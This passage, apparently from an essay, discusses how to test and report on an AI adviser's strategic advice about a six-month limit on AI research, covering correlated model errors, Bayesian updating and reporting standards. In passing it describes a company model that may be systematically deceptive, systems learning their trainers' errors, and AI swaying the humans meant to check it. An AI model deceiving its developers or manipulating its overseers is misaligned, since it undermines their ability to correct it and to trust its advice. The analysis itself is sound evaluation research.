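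Discussion can produce agreement for bad reasons, such as deference to a confident colleague, though the researchers told the raters to change a rating only because of the arguments. Raters with opposite views on whether an objection's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on its strength, which is more reassuring. Large disagreements most often arose because raters read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail an objection needs. But the raters were a small group, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other people might have disagreed about more.

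A model might also score well by rating the style of the objections, without following the arguments. In the 2025 version of the dataset, the long objections that the researchers wrote were almost always strong, and those written by language models were disproportionately weak.

Correlation also has a weakness similar to the one in perturbation tests. If a model rated every objection half as strong as the experts did, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. It would rank the objections to the six-month limit correctly but underestimate how far the strongest one should lower the 62%. The official can therefore use a high-scoring model to find the most serious objections, but should judge for herself whether they are strong enough to reverse the advice.

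Judging the reasoning can separate an adviser with a sound world model from one whose wrong model leads it into false claims or bad arguments. It is less useful when the wrong model rests on a plausible assumption that nobody can check. Advisers A and B could agree that the research might move elsewhere and that this is the main objection to the limit, but still disagree about how much would move.

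### Reproducing unpublished research

A tester can also examine an adviser's reasoning by asking it to repeat research it cannot have read, such as the unpublished work Greenblatt suggests using. For the six-month limit, a government laboratory might have a confidential study of ways to hide AI research from inspectors. The tester would give the adviser the information the laboratory started with and ask it to do the same study. The laboratory's researchers would then compare the adviser's reasoning and conclusions with their own.

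An adviser that found the same hiding places would probably not be reciting, since no published text contains the answer. It would also have shown that it can think about evasion roughly as well as the laboratory. This result could distinguish it from an adviser whose model is worse than the experts' own, but not from one whose model is wrong in the same way as theirs.

Greenblatt worries that developers may create such a shared error by training a system on human judgements, or by keeping the training methods that human judges like best. Either way, the system would approximate human judgement, including its errors. In fields such as philosophy, he writes, people cannot get a highly accurate answer for comparison just by spending more effort. The system would then do well at reproducing unpublished research because it had learned the researchers' mistakes.

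His proposal to vary the human oversight in training could help detect this. Suppose developers train one system using judges who often overlook the possibility of secret data centres, and test it using judges who do not. If the system also overlooks this possibility, it has learned its judges' error, and a system trained by the best available judges may have learned their errors. If it does better than the people who trained it, that is some reason to think it reasons for itself.

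The tester could look for the same thing in the unpublished work by choosing a project in which the researchers later found a serious mistake, and giving the adviser only the information they had before they found it. An imitator would tend to repeat the mistake, and a better reasoner would sometimes avoid it. With enough such projects, she could tell the two apart, provided that the later corrections are right. Few organisations are likely to have many such cases and be willing to share them.

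### Agreement among advisers

The official could put her question to several AI systems. If they reach the same recommendation through different reasoning, the recommendation is less likely to be the result of a mistake that only one of them makes.

The biologist Richard Levins made the best-known argument of this type in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a population leaves something out. But Levins argued that if several models that simplify in different ways give the same result, the result probably depends on what they share and not on the details of any one of them.

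Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993. They accepted that if one of the models is true, a result that all the models share must also be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence. The models may agree only because they share a false assumption. For example, three analyses of the six-month limit, based on game theory, economics and the history of treaties, could all recommend accepting it because they all assume that the restricted research would stop.

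The value of agreement therefore depends on whether the advisers make their mistakes independently. Suppose three advisers each recommend the better option 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, unanimous advice is right 93% of the time. Now suppose half the time all three follow the same source, which is also right 70% of the time. Unanimous advice is then right only 76% of the time, little better than asking one adviser.

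Language models share many of their errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Across the questions, the actual share was spread fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%.

Using better models does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest comparison covered 349 models, found that more accurate models had more errors in common. One model from Google and another from the company Writer had no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the pattern, because when the key is wrong, two good models would both give the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

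*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The official could not simply use the best model instead, because her question has no known answer that would help her identify it. These studies used questions with known answers, and errors might overlap less on strategic advice. But the literature on limiting AI research is small, and the main models have probably all been trained on it.

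The tester can make the advisers' reasoning more varied by assigning them different assumptions. She could tell one to assume that most of the restricted research would stop, another that half of it would, and a third that nearly all of it would move elsewhere. These assumptions roughly cover the possibilities, so one of them should be close to the truth, which partly meets Orzack and Sober's condition. If all three advisers recommended a right to leave the agreement early, that recommendation would not depend on how much research moves, though the recommendation to accept probably would.

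Agreement can thus help to distinguish a sound model from a wrong model that only one adviser has, but not from a wrong model that all of them share. Disagreement is often more useful, because if two advisers give opposite recommendations, at least one is wrong, and the tester can compare their lists of claims to find where they differ.

### Having later AI systems grade today's advice

Ozzie Gooen, who develops forasting tools, has proposed asking future AI systems to grade strategies that an AI system or a person recommends today. In ten years, people would ask the AI evaluator they trust most to grade the strategy on a numerical scale. Until then, forecasting systems would predict that grade, so the official would have a figure to use. The people involved could instead agree to delay the grading until an AI system is good enough to do it.

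This would give forecasters something to predict that others can later score, even when the question has no clear outcome. The grader would know what had happened in the meantime and might reason better than anyone can today. For example, it might learn from inspection records how much of the restricted research had moved, which could distinguish adviser A from adviser B.

The grader would still have to estimate what would have happened if the government had refused, which requires its own world model. If its developers trained it on the same literature as today's advisers, it might share the advisers' mistakes, and forecasters would then score well by predicting a mistaken grade. The company that built it might also have an interest in whether governments limit AI research.

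A more immediate problem for the official is that a forecast of the grade contains no information from the future. A forecasting system would predict a high grade for accepting if it assumed most of the restricted research would stop, and a low grade if it assumed the research would move. Asking for the forecast today would therefore reproduce the disagreement between A and B.

The forecasts would be more credible if the systems making them had a good record. Researchers could start building a record now by asking a current model to grade strategic advice from 2023, then checking whether models from 2023 can predict the grades. They would need to include some advice whose results are clear, to check that the grader can recognise good advice.

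A shorter delay might help the government too. If the six-month limit comes up for renewal, the official could ask a newer system to grade the original advice using what the inspectors have found by then. The grade would come too late to affect the original decision to accept, but the official could still use it when deciding whether to renew.

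## How to report the results and how far to rely on the advice

The official will probably read only a one-page summary of the results. A tester who runs every test properly can still mislead her in that summary.

### What each result allows the tester to say

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test. Calling the adviser "validated" is a common mistake, since the word doesn't specify which inference the pass supports. The same pass can be good evidence that the adviser did not recite its answer and almost no evidence that it is right about the six-month limit.

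The tester should therefore write down each inference and judge it separately. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) suggests marking each one as supported, defeated by specific evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or imprecise. It argues against merging these labels into a single score, which would hide the differences between them.

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence could support, using invented results.

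| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence often wrongly drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | Swapping the country names changed the share of "accept" answers by less than 10 points. | The adviser is unbiased. |
| Sensitivity test | Support fell when we made violations harder to detect, as experts had predicted. | The adviser understands inspections. |
| Consistency check | We found no contradictions among its answers to 40 related questions. | Its probabilities are accurate. |
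| Historical test | A version trained on older text was right about 35 of 50 past agreements, which we chose by a fixed rule. | It is right about this agreement 70% of the time. |
| Short-term predictions | Its forecasts about the rival were more accurate than our analysts' over the past three months. | It knows what would happen if we accepted. |
| Game | It adapted to unfamiliar rules and won more often than the built-in AI. | It is a good strategist. |
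| Judging the reasoning | Reviewers found no errors in the claims they could check. | The argument is correct. |
| Unpublished research | It reached the same conclusions as a study it could not have read. | Those conclusions are true. |
| Agreement among advisers | Five AI systems recommended accepting. | Five independent opinions favour accepting. |

A summary can also mislead by joining two true sentences. Reynolds says companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, or made-up content, because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found that tools from two large providers hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

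Suppose the official reads that the adviser passed its tests and that expert reviewers catch 90% of errors in AI advice. The 90% is probably too high for this adviser, so more than one in ten of its errors may reach her. An adviser that passes its tests is more likely to be a strong one, and strong advisers' errors may be harder to catch because they are more plausible. For example, the reviewers could be catching 95% of weak advisers' errors but only 50% of strong advisers' errors. The average would still be 90% if weak advisers made eight of every nine errors in the study.

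### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose the summary for the six-month limit reads as follows.

> The adviser has passed validation and understands AI agreements. It is 62% confident that we should accept.

The second sentence overclaims and also misreports the 62%, which is the adviser's probability that accepting turns out better than refusing, not its confidence in the recommendation. A more accurate summary would be longer.

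> The adviser estimates a 62% chance that accepting would leave the country better off than refusing. It recommended accepting only when we told it that more than 58% of the restricted research would stop rather than move elsewhere. Nobody knows the true share. The advice changed little when we swapped the country names, and support for accepting fell when we made violations harder to detect. An adviser that was wrong about how the limit would work could have given the same answers, and we have not assessed whether this one is right. We have low confidence in the basis for the estimate, and would lower the estimate if researchers from a closed laboratory in the rival state resumed their work at another site.

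American intelligence agencies have similar rules for human analysts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says analysts should state the assumptions behind an argument, explain what follows if they are wrong, and name developments that would change the judgement. Analysts must also put the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in separate sentences. The National Intelligence University reports that combining the two in one sentence confused senior readers. The distinction matters here because an adviser could give the same estimate of 62% after studying a thousand similar agreements or none.

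The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so the tester should report the 62% along with the reasons for doubting it.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI agents, recommends reporting any unchecked part of an evaluation as unchecked, rather than assuming it is sound or making up a number for it. The sentence "We have not assessed whether this one is right" follows that recommendation.

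### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Forensic scientists also have to explain evidence to the people who will make the decision. In the *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells them to report how probable their findings are under each side's account of events, and not to report how probable either account is. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which the court can combine with the other evidence.

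In the earlier example, a right model passed the perturbation tests 95% of the time and a wrong one 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. But a reciting adviser passed only 10% of the time, so the ratio against that alternative is 9.5. A tester who reported only the 9.5 would make the pass look like strong evidence that the adviser is right. The guideline warns against choosing an alternative because it makes the ratio large.

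In one of its examples, a suspect accepts that the DNA on his hands came from the alleged victim, but says it got there through ordinary social contact. A very rare DNA profile is strong evidence of whose DNA it is, which nobody disputes, but the court might mistake it for strong evidence of the crime. Similarly, a reader can mistake strong evidence that the adviser used the inspection clause for evidence that it used the clause correctly. In a primer on the guideline, Champod, Biedermann and colleagues note that ambiguous wording of scientific conclusions has contributed to miscarriages of justice.

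The guideline also recommends estimating, before an examination, how probable each possible finding would be under each account. If the examination is unlikely to help, the scientist should tell whoever asked for it. A tester who did this for the six-month limit could warn the official in advance that the perturbation tests might expose recitation but would barely distinguish a right model from a wrong one.

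According to Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method*, Lund and Iyer of NIST, the American standards agency, caution against experts giving likelihood ratios to other people, because unsupported assumptions may drive the conclusions more than the data do. That is a serious concern here, because the 95% and 90% are guesses. The tester should label them as guesses and give her reasons, so that the official can replace them with her own estimates.

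### Adding a historical test to the calculation

After the perturbation tests, the official put the probability that the adviser has a right model at 42%. Suppose the developer then trains a version of the adviser only on older text, and this version passes a historical test. The official judges that an adviser with a right model would pass 70% of the time, one with a wrong model that tracks the stated features 35%, and one that recites 20%.

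| Kind of adviser | Probability before the historical test | Chance of passing | Product | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting | 0.044 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Right world model | 0.422 | 0.70 | 0.295 | 0.60 |
| Wrong world model that tracks the stated features | 0.533 | 0.35 | 0.187 | 0.38 |

A pass raises the probability of a right model to 60%. The odds that the model is right double, from 0.79 to 1.58, because a right model is twice as likely to pass as a wrong one. If advisers without a right model still recommend the better option half the time, the chance that the recommendation is correct rises from 71% to 80%. A failure would have cut the probability of a right model to 25%.

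The result depends on how closely the historical cases resemble the six-month limit. If they resemble it less, a model could do well on them and still be wrong about the limit. Suppose a right model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The odds that the model is right are then 0.79 × 1.3, or about 1, which is a probability of about 50%.

All of these inputs are judgements. The next table changes them one at a time and shows the probability that a model is right once it has passed both tests.

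| Judgement | Range | Probability of a right model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that the adviser is reciting | 5% to 50% | 61% to 59% |
| Share of wrong models that pass the perturbation tests | 95% to 50% | 59% to 72% |
| How many times likelier a right model is than a wrong one to pass the historical test | 1.3 to 3 | 50% to 69% |
| Starting odds of a right model against a wrong one | 0.25 to 2 | 34% to 80% |

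The starting odds matter most over these ranges. They are the official's view, before any testing, of how likely an AI system is to understand an agreement like this one. Two officials with different starting odds could read the same report, do the arithmetic correctly and end up at 34% and 80%.

The ranges are judgements too, and doubling the third input would have the same effect on the odds as doubling the fourth. But the official can do more to improve her estimate of the third. She could ask historians which past agreements depended on stopping people from moving their work elsewhere, and give those cases more weight.

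### Acting on advice that may be wrong

The official can use some of the advice without trusting the 62%. For example, the adviser might point out that the draft agreement does not cover computers rented in a third country. She can judge for herself whether that is a problem, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes of her time. So she can use the adviser to find options and considerations even if she thinks its world model is probably wrong.

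She should also prefer steps that the government can reverse. For example, it could propose a 30-day first phase, after which either side may withdraw. If adviser B is right and most of the restricted research moves, the country could leave after one month instead of six. The first phase would also produce evidence if inspectors recorded how much computing power the rival left idle.

The rival might behave well for 30 days to secure the rest of the agreement, so a good first month would not prove much. Some effects would also be permanent, because the rival's inspectors would remember what they saw in the country's data centres.

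Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile only if a plausible result would change the decision. Another batch of rewordings would probably produce another pass and leave the official's decision unchanged. A satellite survey for undeclared data centres could be more useful.

Suppose she accepts the adviser's earlier breakdown, with a 70% chance that the rival keeps to the limit. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the survey finds hidden data centres. If it does, the chance that the rival keeps to the limit falls to 30%, the overall figure falls to 38%, and she should refuse. If it finds none, the two figures rise to 80% and 68%, and she should accept. Without the survey, she accepts and has a 62% chance of choosing the better option. With it, her chance is

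0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 68% ≈ 67%

The survey thus raises her chance of choosing the better option by about five percentage points. But the rival might withdraw its offer while she waits. That would leave the country where refusing would have left it, and refusing has only a 38% chance of being the better option. On these figures, she should wait only if the chance of losing the offer is below about 17%. The calculation ignores how much better one option is than the other. It also relies on the adviser's own probabilities, so she should repeat it with those of an expert who disagrees.

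### How an adviser should respond to an important question

The adviser could itself have suggested the first phase and the survey. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) proposed that AI systems make such suggestions more often. Its author spent a couple of days inventing scenarios, wrote the advice an AI system should ideally give in each, and compared it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The systems often went straight into detailed analysis even when they could have recognised that they lacked the context to give useful advice.

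In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development. The company's safety team cannot rule out that its latest model is systematically deceptive, and two competitors are not pausing and are rumoured to be close to the same level of ability. The author rated the systems' answers "fairly bad" because they mostly analysed the strategic situation at length and rarely questioned how the company was making the decision.

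The ideal answer includes options besides simply pausing or continuing. One is a 90-day pause to work on tools for understanding the model, after which the company resumes if it has resolved the uncertainty. Others are contacting the competitors, since the rumours may be wrong, and bringing in the board and outside auditors. The answer also includes the question of what evidence would be enough to make the company pause, because anyone in the chief executive's position would be tempted to find reasons to carry on.

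The note includes draft instructions for AI developers. Under these instructions, an AI adviser should ask clarifying questions, look for options the user has missed, and consider whether the user is taking enough care over an important decision. It should disagree openly, tell the user when it raises a consideration they did not ask about, and leave the decision to them.

Too much of this would be annoying, and under the draft, the adviser should answer a clear question when it has enough context. In another scenario, an executive dividing computing power among teams has no time for a longer process. Ideally, the adviser accepts that delay has real drawbacks and recommends a meaningful increase for the team working on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

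The author calls the conclusions very tentative. They rest on one person's reading of answers to a handful of invented questions, and newer models may do better. Still, the proposal shows a gap in the perturbation tests, whose fixed answer format doesn't let the adviser ask questions. In a separate test, the tester could delete an essential fact, such as what happens if one side breaks the limit, and count how often the adviser asks about it.

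### Comparing the adviser with the alternative

Human advisers face the same gap. An arms control expert who gives the official a 40% probability must also assume where the restricted research would go, and no record of similar agreements shows whether that assumption is right. The expert is harder to test than an AI in one respect, because a tester can't ask the same question 500 times with different country names when the expert remembers the first version.

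People have also made large mistakes about new technology. According to JumpLeap, a newsletter on corporate strategy, AT&T abandoned the mobile phone market after a forecast that was wrong by a factor of about 100. It later paid $11.5 billion for McCaw Cellular to get back in. Forethought's *Design Sketches* describes a more ordinary problem, which is that people often know less than they could when they make a decision, because they have limited time to study the question. An AI adviser can help with that even if its forecasts are no better than theirs.

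This is a good argument against refusing to use AI advice until someone proves that its world model is right. No human adviser could meet that standard either. The official should ask whether the AI's advice is better than the advice she would otherwise have, or whether using both would improve her decision.

There are still reasons to treat AI advice differently from a human expert's. Reynolds points out that people can copy one AI component into many applications, so the same error can recur in all of them. A mistaken model could mislead both parties to an agreement, whereas an expert's mistake might mislead only one government. The Business Times adds that AI can sway the human judgement meant to check it.

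Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, suggests that if rival governments had advisers whose reasoning they could both trust, they might understand their situation better and find agreements that benefit everyone. But he acknowledges that it may be too hard to confirm that the advice is wise, and that trustworthy advisers may take much longer to build than merely smarter ones.

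The government may have to answer the rival before anyone solves these problems. If the official has until Friday and her only other source is a hurried memo from a colleague who has never worked on AI, the adviser's analysis could improve the decision even if its world model is as likely to be wrong as right. If she can consult experienced weapons inspectors and engineers who run large data centres, she should rely less on the 62% figure and ask them about the assumptions behind it.
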